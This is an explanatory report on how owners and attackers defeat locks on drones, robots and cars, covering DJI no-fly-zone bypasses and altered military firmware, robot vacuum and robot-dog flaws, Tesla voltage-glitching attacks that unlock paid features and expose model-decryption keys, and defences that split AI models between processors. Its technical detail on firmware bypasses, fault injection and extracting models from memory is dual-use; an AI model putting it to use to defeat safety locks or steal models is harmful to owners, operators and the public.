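The list of zones may be out of date, because an authority can close airspace within hours and the drone uses the last list it downloaded. Some dangerous places are never listed. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *As Wildfire Season Continues to Heat up, Interior Partners with Industry* states that crews control 98% of wildfires within 24 hours, before fire managers request a flight restriction. The department gave its fire reports to DJI and other companies to narrow this gap.

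Finally, a pilot can obtain an unlock by giving a false reason, because a verified account identifies the pilot without confirming that the reason is true. DJI's guide fairly calls this arrangement an accountability mechanism, since the account provides a name to follow up after the flight.

### Owners who wanted the lock gone

In 2017, the Russian company Coptersafe was selling modifications that let DJI drones enter no-fly zones, according to The Verge's *DJI drones can get past no-fly zones thanks to this Russian software*. DroneLife (2017) reported that DJI responded by warning about liability and lost warranties. Hobbyists also worked on the problem for free, documenting the messages that parts of a DJI drone send each other. Some of them leaked keys that decrypt parts of the firmware.

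Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* that the leaked keys worked, and gave the fullest account of how well DJI had protected its drones. DJI's protection was better than Unitree's because DJI both signed and encrypted its firmware, and used different keys for different modules. But on some models, the start-up program checked the signature on the radio chip's firmware and then applied small unsigned patch files. Anyone who could supply such a file could change code that had already passed the check.

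The team found most of its other flaws by fuzzing, which means sending a device huge numbers of odd commands and watching for problems. It tried about 7.8 million commands and monitored the phone app as well as the drone, because some flaws change a setting shown on the screen without causing a crash. A full run took about nine hours. In total, the team found 16 vulnerabilities in four of the five devices it tested. Someone who had compromised the pilot's phone could trigger 14 of them, and some made the drone fall out of the air.

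Schiller and colleagues found several flaws in DJI drones that gave root access, which they regarded as the precondition for disabling flight limits. They did not remove a no-fly zone, so the study does not show that root access was enough to do so. DJI fixed all the bugs they reported.

Schiller's team also examined DroneID, a signal that carries the position of the drone and its pilot. DJI sold a receiver for it, AeroScope, to police forces and operators of sensitive sites, and had stated that the signal was encrypted, but the team found that it wasn't. Bender (2022), in *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted*, independently found the same using inexpensive radio equipment. Schiller's team could also make a drone broadcast a false position for its pilot and change a serial number that DJI had described as immutable. DroneID could therefore help authorities identify honest pilots, but it was unreliable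 against anyone who tampered with it.

### Altered firmware in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gave many people a strong reason to remove DJI's limits. When Ukraine asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using AeroScope to locate Ukrainian drone pilots, the company replied that the function "cannot be turned off". Researchers had already shown in 2018 that it could be, and in May 2022 programmers released free software that hid drones from AeroScope, according to C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022). DJI tried to suppress the workaround.

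On the Russian side, a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front released altered firmware named "1001" in the summer of 2023. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, it removes no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, switches off DroneID, and lets the drone fly without satellite navigation. The group began with the Mavic 3 and later added other DJI models.

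The number of altered drones is uncertain, because every total comes from the Russian side.

| Date | Claimed total | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2024 | More than 90,000 | The developers |
| 16 August 2024 | 100,000 | The developers |
| 2 March 2025 | 200,000 | The developers |
| End of May 2025 | 250,000 | The service centres that install the firmware |
| 2026 | More than 400,000 | Russian military bloggers |

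Samuel Bendett, an analyst who follows Russian military technology, doubted the 2024 claim, and DroneXL (2024) noted that nobody could verify it independently. Shakirov finds the figures plausible. The growth between August 2024 and March 2025 was about 500 drones a day, so with more than 400 service centres, each would have to alter only one or two a day. Robotics Press' *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus* cites the 2026 total via Bendett and treats it only as an order of magnitude. Even if the developers exaggerated tenfold in 2025, they had unlocked at least 20,000 drones. The unlocking was a class break in ordinary use, at a cost per drone that volunteers could afford.

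The developers of the Russian firmware that removed DJI's limits also restricted access to it. To keep it from civilians and Ukraine, they did not publish it, and installed it only from laptops that they supplied to service centres and updated from their server. In mid-2025, unknown attackers broke into that server and shut it down. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reported that the developers told operators to disconnect the laptops. The attack could interrupt new installations, but it did not restore DJI's limits on drones already altered.

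### Pilots who had not checked the map

All of this concerns determined users, who know the rule and will spend money or effort to break it. Careless users haven't looked at the map or don't know it exists. A small obstacle can stop them because they never planned to get around it.

A former member of a counter-drone team wrote in Commercial UAV News that DJI's geofencing gave police time to find pilots before take-off. "Dozens and dozens of times", the team detected a DJI drone in closed airspace whose pilot kept switching it off and on, apparently trying to work out why the motors would not start. The same writer says that geofencing never stopped anyone willing to obtain an unlock code or a hack. This is one person's first-hand recollection, but it explains how the lock could be useful even though it was easy to defeat.

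The best measurement comes from Embry-Riddle, an American aeronautical university. Its researchers put an AeroScope on a three-storey building near Daytona Beach's airport for 13 days in May 2018. They identified 192 drone flights according to the Flight Safety Foundation, or 190 according to the abstract of *Evaluating Small UAS Near Midair Collision Risk Using AeroScope and ADS-B*. They compared the flights with DJI's zones and concluded that the zones were "relatively ineffective" unless they imposed operational restrictions. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* reported that zones that only warned the pilot, or that the pilot could easily override, did not deter many flights.

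The study was short and covered only one airport. Because it counted flights, it would have missed pilots whom the lock had kept on the ground. But its result is directly relevant to DJI's later decision, because it suggests that a warning is a poor substitute for a block.

### The collision near Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, Peter Akemann launched a DJI Mini 3 Pro from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades fire. The drone flew at least 2,500 metres, out of his sight, and hit a firefighting plane. The crew safely landed the plane, which had a hole in its left wing. It was out of service while the fire burned. The repair cost at least $65,169, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025).

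DJI's geofencing was still in force in the United States at the time of the collision, and the company withdrew it four days later. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also temporarily restricted drone flights near the fires. Akemann's lawyers said that he had relied on the geofence and that it had failed, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025).

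DJI's simpler explanation, reported in Hollister's *The drone pilot who took out an LA firefighting plane pleads guilty*, is that even its older software would not keep a drone out of a temporary zone unless the user had first let it download the updated list. An outdated list is therefore the most likely reason the drone flew on, but this is inferred from how the system generally worked. Neither DJI nor the prosecutors have published an examination of this drone's database.

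Moore wrote in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the plane's path that day appeared to stay outside the restricted areas. If so, even a current list of those areas would not have helped. The prosecutors' account places restrictions "near" the wildfires but doesn't say whether the aircraft collided inside or outside them. Either way, the lock did not prevent the collision, and the defence says the user was relying on it.

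In an earlier case, in 2017, a drone collided with an Army helicopter in an area under temporary flight restrictions. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, found that the drone's pilot had relied only on DJI's app for airspace information, and that the app's function for temporary restrictions was not active at the time. Geofencing was weakest in newly restricted airspace, where careless pilots most needed it.

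### From blocking to warnings

DJI removed its no-fly zone blocks in Europe first. It dropped them in Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, in January 2024, and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June. DJI (2025) then announced the same change for the United States from 13 January 2025, with the remaining EU countries due that month. The former no-fly zones became enhanced warning zones. Once pilots accepted the update in the app, they could dismiss the alert and fly.

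DJI gave practical reasons. An American pilot could get the FAA's approval to fly near an airport within moments through an automated system, but then had to wait for DJI's staff to approve the same flight. About half of urban areas in the United States lie in controlled airspace, Welsh said, so even a roof inspection could need both approvals. Rescue teams also lost time, although DJI knew of no death caused by a delay. DJI's zones also followed an international template for airports that did not always match the FAA's map.

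DJI argued more broadly that pilots are responsible for where they fly, and that no regulator had made geofencing compulsory in more than ten years. The FAA confirmed to Hunterbrook that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers". Welsh said the lock "was never going to stop a bad actor", and the evidence from Coptersafe to the "1001" firmware supports him. But DJI went further and said the system had always been for education rather than enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with a lock that prevented drones from taking off.

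Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, and expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace. DJI argued that authorities could now rely on remote identification (Remote ID), but Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), which quoted Schulman's posts, noted that owners of drones under 250 grams can switch it off, and that the drone that hit the plane was in that class. Others suspected retaliation because the announcement came ten days after the US government took a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denied this, and the earlier change in Europe supports the denial.

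Nobody seems to have counted incursions before and after the change. DJI reported "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe but gave no figures. ASSURE, an American university research group that studied drone traffic, warned that the removal raised safety and security concerns, but this was a forecast. The period with geofencing also lacks a clean baseline. The FBI counted unauthorised drone incidents "well into the double digits" in the first days of the Los Angeles fires, but there is no published breakdown by make. European countries lost the blocks at different times, so a researcher could study the effect by comparing those that changed in January 2024 with those that changed a year later.

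In November 2025, DJI announced that it was extending the change to its remaining no-fly zones. However, the pirated flight app can turn off Remote ID, which DJI had cited as a reason it no longer needed the blocks.

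## How common are such weaknesses across robots, and how often are they fixed?

Unitree and DJI sell popular machines that researchers can afford to take apart, so their flaws may not be typical of robots in general. An open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them gives a broader count. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched it on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

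The group had assessed 1,134 recorded flaws. An attacker could exploit 897 of them (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only 8 require someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably require the attacker to already have some access to the machine's software, because that is the remaining category in the usual scoring system.

The records include 255 flaws specific to robots. An attacker could use 167 of those (65.5%) over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It also judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but this does not mean that anyone has carried out such attacks.

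The security company VicOne helped build the database. The organisers of the related Robotic Hacking Village are listed on CTFtime, a site for hacking contests, as the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7. VicOne helps robot makers and operators find security risks, according to The Robot Report, so it benefits commercially when they worry about such flaws. This gives readers a reason to check the database's classifications, which they can do because the database is open.

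### Vacuums that accepted other owners' credentials

A researcher who publishes as tokay0 extracted a digital certificate that identifies a Shark robot vacuum to the cloud service of its maker, SharkNinja. SharkNinja had set the permissions so broadly that a certificate from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. The vacuums ran those commands with root access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

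Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester quoted by Rogerson (2026) in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, called this a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The service checked which vacuum was connecting but not which vacuums it was allowed to control. Unitree had made much the same mistake when its cloud service gave G1 keys to people who did not own the robots.

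In 24 hours, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those vacuums replied to a probe. He took over only vacuums he had bought himself, so 673,816 is an estimate of how many were exposed. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) reported that another Shark model with older firmware had stricter permissions. SharkNinja may therefore have introduced the mistake in later products.

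An owner of DJI's Romo vacuum found a similar fault by accident. Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to help write an app for driving his Romo with a PlayStation controller. DJI's server then accepted his credentials for about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's government computer security team. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* reported that Azdoufal could also reach 13 million conversations recorded by another company's companion robots.

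### Owners who root their own vacuums

The security researcher Dennis Giese has spent years helping people get root access to their robot vacuums. Many of these owners want to stop the vacuum from sending data to its maker. Giese said in Engadget's *With some tech savvy, you can disconnect your robot vacuum* that owners can't see what these machines record or upload.

Giese and braelynn's *Sucking dust and cutting grass* says that by the end of 2023, researchers had been presenting such methods for five years, for vacuums from Roborock, Dreame, Xiaomi and some smaller companies. Manufacturers responded with secure boot, encrypted storage and cryptography of their own design, according to Giese's talk summary on InfoconDB, *Robots with lasers and cameras (but no security)*. The talk also presented new ways to gain access to the robots.

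Secure boot had already failed on other vacuums. In *Vacuums in the Cloud*, Ullrich, Classen and colleagues bypassed this start-up check on Neato and Vorwerk models and read the firmware, even though the makers had taken several measures against tampering.

Valetudo is free software that lets a vacuum work without its maker's cloud. Valetudo's *Dreame rooting and installation* describes how to root Dreame vacuums through a debugging feature that Dreame left in its firmware. On some models, Dreame added secure boot with a key burned into the chip, which complicates the method. Each owner has to connect to the vacuum's circuit board, so the method takes more effort per unit than a download like the Go1 kit, and a stranger outside the house can't use it.

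Giese and braelynn showed owners of Ecovacs robots how to get root access and also asked whether someone could use the robots to spy on their owners. In a January 2025 advisory, reproduced by the security-flaw search service Vulners, the US government warned that an attacker within Bluetooth range or with suitable network access could take complete control of an Ecovacs vacuum or lawnmower.

### Robot dogs, exoskeletons and factory robots

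Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three serious flaws. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch its cameras and steer it. Someone with a modified app could join a session unnoticed. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

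These flaws expose the operator to strangers. The open administration page might also be useful to a buyer, but INCIBE mentions no function that Ghost Robotics withholds from buyers.

In 2017, the security company IOActive found nearly 50 security flaws in more than a dozen robots, including industrial arms that work alongside people, according to its *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026). In 2026, IOActive and Alias Robotics used an AI agent to examine a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. They found 38 flaws, 30 of them rated critical or high.

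Every Hookii Neomow lawnmower had the same credentials for the maker's messaging server. Starting from one lawnmower, the testers found 267 connected machines and confirmed that they could command any of them. Anyone within 70 metres could send motor commands to the exoskeleton. The window cleaner accepted new firmware without checking a signature, which would help an owner replace its software as much as it would help an attacker.

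Flaws in factory robots can also extend across manufacturers. *Robot Motion Servers*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a flaw affecting robots from many makers. The flaw involves programs on a robot's controller that receive the positions to which the robot should move. Researchers from Trend Micro, Politecnico di Milano and EURECOM found that a nearby attacker could use these programs to run their own code. Factories already program their own robots, so the flaw probably gave them little access they didn't already have.

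Default passwords on MiR's mobile robots, which carry goods around factories and warehouses, caused two other problems. Anyone on the robot's network could derive a valid access token from a published password and copy the stored maps, according to a record in GCVE (2020), a public catalogue of flaws. In another record, default credentials on a safety controller allowed someone to disable safety features (GCVE, 2020), which a hurried operator could do as easily as an intruder.

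| Product | Did the finding open a lock for the owner? | Did it expose the device to strangers? |
|---|---|---|
| Shark vacuums | Partly; it gave root access, but the owner first had to extract a certificate | Yes, over the internet |
| DJI Romo | Yes, control through a home-made app | Yes, over the internet |
| Rooted Dreame vacuums | Yes, root access and use without the cloud | No, the method requires handling the device |
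| Ecovacs robots | Yes, root access | Yes, from nearby or over a network |
| Vision 60 | None reported | Yes, from nearby |
| Hookii lawnmower | Yes, root access | Yes, through the maker's server |
| HOBOT window cleaner | Potentially, through unsigned firmware | Yes, from nearby |
| Industrial motion servers | Probably little | Yes, from a nearby network |
| MiR robots | Yes, safety features could be disabled | Yes, from the robot's network |

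### What the counts leave out

A flaw enters a public database only after someone has chosen a product, found the flaw and published it, so the 255 robot records are not a random sample of robots. The 65.5% figure does not mean that two-thirds of robots are open to anyone on the internet. A robot may have no record because it withstood every attempt, or because it is expensive and no outsider has tested it. Azdoufal alone made both the Romo and the companion robot findings.

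The totals also depend on how hard people search. IOActive estimates that a consultant with AI tools can now cover in hours what used to take weeks. If that is right, the number of known flaws will rise even if new robots are no less secure than old ones.

Databases also differ in what they count as a flaw. When Alias Robotics announced an earlier archive in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, it held more than 280 flaws. By June 2020, its entry numbers had passed 2,500, more than twice the 1,134 records that the new group assessed in 2026. The older archive accepted weaknesses that nobody had shown to be exploitable, which probably explains part of the difference. Neither total is a good measure of how many flaws robots have.

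The database probably undercounts attacks that require physical access, which are the ones that most threaten software locks on usage. Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required touching the hardware, but an owner can always do that, and owners of robot vacuums often get into their robots this way. People who find such a method may not report it as a security flaw, because the maker might then block it.

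Conversely, many recorded flaws would not unlock anything. A stranger who copies a MiR robot's map has caused a breach, but the robot's owner could already see the map. Even root access does not unlock a feature by itself, as with Unitree's robots.

The group confirmed fixes for 127 robot flaws, but some of the other 128 may also have been fixed. A maker may have repaired a flaw without announcing it, or released an update that nobody outside the company has tested, as apparently happened with Unitree's G1. If makers had fixed half of the 128, the true repair rate would be about 75%.

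The public CVE catalogue contains no information about fixes, according to its own description, quoted in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*. Anyone who wants to know whether a weakness was fixed has to search the makers' notices. This may explain part of the gap between robots and AI software, because much AI software is open source and has a public history of changes.

Still, poor records probably aren't the whole explanation. When IOActive reported its findings in 2017, four of six makers replied. Two promised fixes but never delivered them, and one flaw took more than a year to patch. In 2026, the exoskeleton's maker, Hypershell, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* that robot makers are rarely held accountable for security, so the burden falls on users.

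### Repairs on the server and on the robot

The Shark flaw shows that a maker can repair a server quickly once it decides to. The researcher reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. SharkNinja acknowledged the report on 12 March and later promised a fix by 10 July, but missed that date. The researcher published his findings on 13 July, and SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July, 141 days after the report but only 7 after publication. The company only had to narrow the permissions in its own Amazon account, so the delay probably had more to do with priorities than technical difficulty.

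The repair protected all the affected vacuums without any action by their owners. If it had required a firmware update and, hypothetically, 90% of owners had installed it, about 67,000 of the vacuums that answered the probe would have stayed vulnerable. Automatic updates reduce the number left vulnerable, but they can't reach a robot that its owner keeps offline. DJI sent out automatic patches for the Romo, according to Tatar (2026) in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*, and Tom's Hardware reported that DJI fixed the flaw within weeks.

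A maker can fix a flaw on its server only if the attack involves that server. The Vision 60 flaws concern the local connection between the robot and its app, so Ghost Robotics would have to update software that customers already have. INCIBE reported on 27 July 2026 that no solution was available, and Modern Robotics & A.I. repeated this on 4 December.

Fixing a flaw on the server can also leave a weakness on the device. Shark vacuums pass short commands from the cloud to a program that runs them with root access. SharkNinja restricted who could send those commands, without needing to change the firmware. The vacuums presumably still run whatever commands the cloud service sends, so an attacker who broke into that service could still control them.

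Server fixes are less effective against an owner who wants to keep a lock open. SharkNinja can stop one customer's certificate from reaching another customer's vacuum, but that change doesn't remove root access that someone has gained by opening their own machine. A vacuum that runs Valetudo works without its maker's server, and its owner can refuse new firmware. Dreame can burn a secure boot key into the chips of new models, but this doesn't change the vacuums it has already sold without one.

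## Can a device keep its keys and its model from its owner?

A decryption key, unlike the secure boot key in a newer Dreame vacuum, has to stay secret on the machine that uses it. So does an AI model that a company wants to keep from competitors. The maker can limit how long either is readable, or confine it to a part of the chip that is hard to reach, but the owner still has physical access to the chip.

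Keys are easier to protect than models. An encryption key is usually 16 or 32 bytes long, and a chip designer can connect it to a small circuit that decrypts data on request but never outputs the key. A model is thousands to billions of times larger, and the processor may have to read nearly all of it to produce one answer. The most secure part of a chip seldom has enough memory or speed to hold and run a model.

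### What each protection leaves exposed

The simplest choice is to store the model as an ordinary file. Anyone who unpacks the app or copies the device's storage then has a working model.

Developers can obfuscate a model file by stripping out the names of its parts or turning it into program code. This makes the model harder to understand or adapt, but someone who copies the file can still run it.

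File encryption, which Unitree used on the G1, stops someone who has only copied the stored file from reading it. But someone who can inspect the running program's memory can copy the decrypted model without learning the key.

Secure boot keeps the owner from installing a program that copies the memory, but it does not itself hide any data. The owner can still exploit a flaw in the signed software or physically disturb the chip while it checks a signature.

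A trusted execution environment (TEE) should protect the decrypted model even from someone with root access, but only if the model fits inside it and the hardware withstands physical attacks by an owner with instruments.

### Models in phone apps

Phone apps were an early test of the weaker protections. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores. Of these, 1,468 contained machine-learning models, for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards, and 602 of those (41%) left the models unencrypted. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

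The team counted obfuscated models as unprotected, so some of the 602 developers had made at least a small effort to protect their models. It also excluded 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no model. These apps presumably downloaded the model after installation.

The researchers then selected 82 apps that appeared to encrypt their models and tried to run them on their own phones while a free analysis tool monitored the memory. They got the machine-learning function to run in 29 apps and recovered decrypted models from 18 of those, or 62%, although the paper gives 66%. They never properly tested most of the other apps, often because the apps required a local phone number or bank account. They had also picked the Chinese apps partly for their popularity, so the percentage is a poor estimate for all encrypted apps.

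In most of the successful cases, the tool captured the decrypted model just before the app released the memory where it had left the model after use. Erasing the model sooner would have prevented this, but the model would still have been in memory while it ran.

Extra encryption made little difference. One loan app encrypted each model separately, then packed the files together and encrypted the package. The team still found the decrypted models in memory, because the app had to remove every layer before using them. The 11 failures aren't evidence that stronger protection worked, because the researchers deliberately kept their tool simple.

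Many apps used the same models because developers had licensed them from suppliers such as the Chinese company SenseTime. The models recovered from 18 apps were used in 347 apps. One model, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person, was in 81 apps, so a developer who protected it well gained little if any of the other 80 apps protected it poorly.

Copying could also save a lot of money. One supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to run its models offline, according to Sun and colleagues. Developers often shipped the licence file unprotected, and the researchers found 60 cases in which different companies' apps shared one licence. The researchers contacted 12 major vendors, and five replied. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those two was waiting for better hardware support.

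Most phones already had a TEE, but it wasn't built to run an app's own model. *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features* (Bove, 2023) examined four services that Android's TEE offers to apps: storing keys, playing copy-protected media, checking fingerprints or faces, and displaying secure confirmation screens. Only 6.7% of 170,550 popular non-game apps called these services directly. More used them through third-party libraries.

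A developer who keeps only the decryption key in the TEE and runs the model outside it leaves the decrypted model exposed in ordinary memory, where Sun's team looked for it. The 2020 percentages are too old to describe today's apps, but any app built this way has the same weakness.

### Tesla's heated seats

Cars have stronger locks than most phone apps. Tesla installs hardware that some buyers haven't paid to use, and sells them access later through the touchscreen or phone app. A small computer called the gateway stores each car's permitted features, including battery capacity, level of driver assistance and rear seat heating.

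The touchscreen is part of a larger computer with an AMD processor. Tesla protects it with secure boot, which begins in a separate security processor that AMD built into the chip. Tesla's protections were much weaker in 2014, when its cars used fixed passwords and accepted unsigned code, according to *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023).

They got past secure boot with voltage glitching, a kind of fault attack. A chip needs a steady supply voltage. If the voltage drops for a tiny fraction of a second, the chip may skip an instruction or get a calculation wrong. Most such errors crash the chip, but if the error affects the instruction that would reject unsigned software, the chip runs the software anyway.

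The AMD security processor first loads a public key and compares its fingerprint with one stored permanently in the chip. The researchers put their own key in its place and lowered the voltage during the comparison. When this glitch worked, the processor accepted their key and any software they had signed with it. A small circuit board restarted the computer after each failure and tried again.

Werling said in *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Theft of In-Car Paid Features* (2023) that the attack needs about $100 of hardware, a soldering iron and some knowledge of electronics. The team also published its code, so others can skip much of the research.

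With root access, the team switched on the rear seat heaters, which were part of a $300 upgrade on some 2021 Model 3 cars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unpatchable AMD Chip Flaw Unlocks Paid Tesla Feature Upgrades*. The researchers did not confirm that they could unlock more expensive options, such as faster acceleration for $2,000 or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software, for $15,000. The team's abstract *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), later published by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, describes the activation of paid features as temporary.

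No software update can remove the weakness in the AMD chip, but Tesla could still protect the rear seat heater setting. The car's gateway accepts some settings only with a valid signature from Tesla, and since software release 2022.44 these have included the rear seat heaters. This protection doesn't depend on keeping a secret in the car. The test car's gateway had older software. On an updated car, someone with root access to the touchscreen computer would also need a flaw in the gateway to change the setting.

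The glitch also has to succeed each time the touchscreen computer starts, which Tesla told the researchers was a relief. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a changed gateway setting survived a normal restart, and a permanently installed circuit could repeat the glitch automatically.

Werling and colleagues used the same attack to extract the credentials that a car uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. The car's computer kept them encrypted under a secret unique to its chip. Software could use this secret but not read it. The researchers captured a value that the chip had calculated from the secret, which was enough to decrypt the credentials without the secret itself.

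These credentials belong to a single car, so extracting them doesn't expose other cars. They may be most useful for repairs, because a used computer can't connect to Tesla's services without the right credentials. In 2023, a used Model 3 computer cost $200 to $400 on eBay, while Tesla charged $1,700 to $2,700 for a new one.

### Tesla's driver-assistance computer

Tesla's driving software and its models run on a separate computer called Autopilot, which has a chip that Tesla designed. In December 2023, the Berlin researchers showed that they had gained root access to the computer, again by glitching the voltage. They extracted code, user data and a key unique to the car.

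The researchers used about €600 of tools, according to Notebookcheck, but needed several months to get the shape of the voltage drop right. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024), they had to hit a window of 25 millionths of a second, in which the chip runs through about 40,000 clock cycles. The glitch let them start a recovery version of Linux that allowed remote login. Some of the stored data remained encrypted and out of reach.

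Keysight was surprised that the chip had no protection against such faults, and said any professional hardware laboratory should be able to do the same. Keysight sells security testing equipment, so it has a reason to make the problem sound serious and easy to test for. But the team's later work supports the criticism. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues attacked the 2023 version of the computer and found no new defences against glitching.

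On the one newer chip measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. At 33 attempts a second, the equipment could be expected to succeed about every six seconds once it was tuned. Most of the effort went into the months of preparation, and someone who copies a working set-up would not have to repeat all of it.

Tesla designed the newer computer to keep its models secret even from the computer's own operating system. The car downloads encrypted weights from Tesla's servers, along with a decryption key that Tesla has encrypted for that car. The computer decrypts the weights only in memory reserved for its neural-network processor.

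The weight-decryption key was briefly readable in the memory of a supporting processor, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the keys an attacker can extract. Someone with that key and the downloaded file could decrypt the weights outside the car, although the researchers do not report publishing or running a copied model. The chip's deepest keys, which stay in hardware slots that software can't read, appeared to be safe.

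Encrypting the key separately for each car does little to protect the model. Cars with the same hardware and software presumably run the same weights, so a competitor needs to open only one of them.

Tesla can't fix the first signature check with an update, because it is part of the chip's permanent start-up program. Tesla could move the weight key into a hardware slot or change which software handles the key. Tesla had not publicly responded to the original Autopilot findings, according to *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*.

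### A plug-in device for Full Self-Driving

In April 2026, Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reported that Tesla owners were buying devices for about €500 to use Full Self-Driving in countries that had not approved it. The devices plug into the car's internal network and bypass the regional lock. Tesla builds the same computer into every car, whether or not a country permits the feature. This method was easier than glitching a chip or extracting a model, which owners didn't need to do because the software was already in the car.

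Tesla looked for signs of the devices in vehicle logs, then switched off the feature remotely. It told some owners in China that the ban was permanent, even if they had paid for FSD. BASENOR's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026), a blog post from a seller of car accessories, said in August that Tesla was lifting some bans, but its source was a social media post.

In April, South Korea's transport ministry asked police to investigate unauthorized activation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving after Tesla Korea reported a software vulnerability, according to Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*. In October, Seoul police referred 80 people to prosecutors and seized 21 devices. Some of the 80 had built their own devices from open-source material, Seoul Shinmun reported in *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명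 무더기 송치* (2026). The 80 are only the people police identified, so the number of altered cars could be much higher. Tom's Hardware reported in *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers for unlocking restricted full self-driving* that suspects also exchanged tips on hiding the activation from the logs.

Tesla's remote checks can make an unlock short-lived, which a lock on the device alone cannot do. They work partly because Tesla owners have good reasons to keep their cars connected, such as the phone app and map updates. Dreame has no similar leverage over the owner of a vacuum that runs Valetudo.

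### Dividing a model between two processors

A maker could keep a model out of ordinary memory by running it entirely inside a TEE. But a phone's TEE has little memory and can't easily use the graphics processor (GPU), which does the heavy arithmetic. More than half of the apps with models in the 2020 study used the GPU. Researchers have therefore tried running most of the calculation on the GPU and keeping a small secret part in the TEE.

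Some designs hide only a few important weights. One called NNSplitter replaces 0.002% of a model's weights with false values, or 200 weights in a model with ten million. The device gives poor answers unless the TEE supplies the corrections. But the false values are easy to spot, as Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) explain in *MirageNet*, drawing on an earlier project called GroupCover. A normal model's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, while the false ones show up as clumps. An attacker can then retrain only those weights.

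Public models help attackers reconstruct the layers of a private model that the TEE hides. Developers usually download a published model and train it a little further for their own task, which leaves many of its weights close to their original values. An attacker can therefore start with the same layers from the public version and adjust them using the device's outputs. This takes far less data than training the missing layers from scratch.

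Attackers can use the same resemblance to undo a disguise even when it covers every weight. Suppose a developer multiplies three weights by a secret number and stores the results as 6.1, 12.0 and 17.9. If the matching public weights are 2, 4 and 6, the secret number is close to 3. A design called Soter multiplied weights in this way, and attackers could reverse it by comparing the disguised weights with public ones.

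One way to avoid this problem is to put nothing private on the GPU. In a design called eNNclave, the GPU runs unchanged layers of a public model, while a few privately trained layers run in the TEE. An attacker who copies everything on the GPU gets only layers that were already public. But the developer can't adjust most of the model to the task, which may make it less accurate.

Zheng and colleagues propose a different method, ConvShatter, for the convolutional layers common in image-recognition models. It splits each weight w into parts:

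w = b + αp

The GPU stores b and p, and the TEE keeps α secret. For an input x, the GPU calculates bx and px separately. The TEE then combines them:

bx + α(px) = (b + αp)x = wx

For example, if b is 1, p is 3 and α is 2, the real weight is 7. With an input of 5, the GPU returns 5 and 15. The TEE calculates 5 + 2 × 15 = 35, which is 7 × 5. The GPU does the larger multiplications without storing the real weight.

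The full method works on whole groups of weights and shares the p parts among them to save work. It also adds decoys and shuffles the order so an attacker can't easily match the pieces with a public model. The TEE adds random noise to the input before it reaches the GPU and removes the noise's effect afterwards.

Zheng and colleagues report that the best existing attacks did no better than random guessing against this design. They also say it requires 16% less extra computation than similarly strong methods, but the abstract still contains a note beside that figure to insert the real value. The figure therefore deserves little weight until they correct it.

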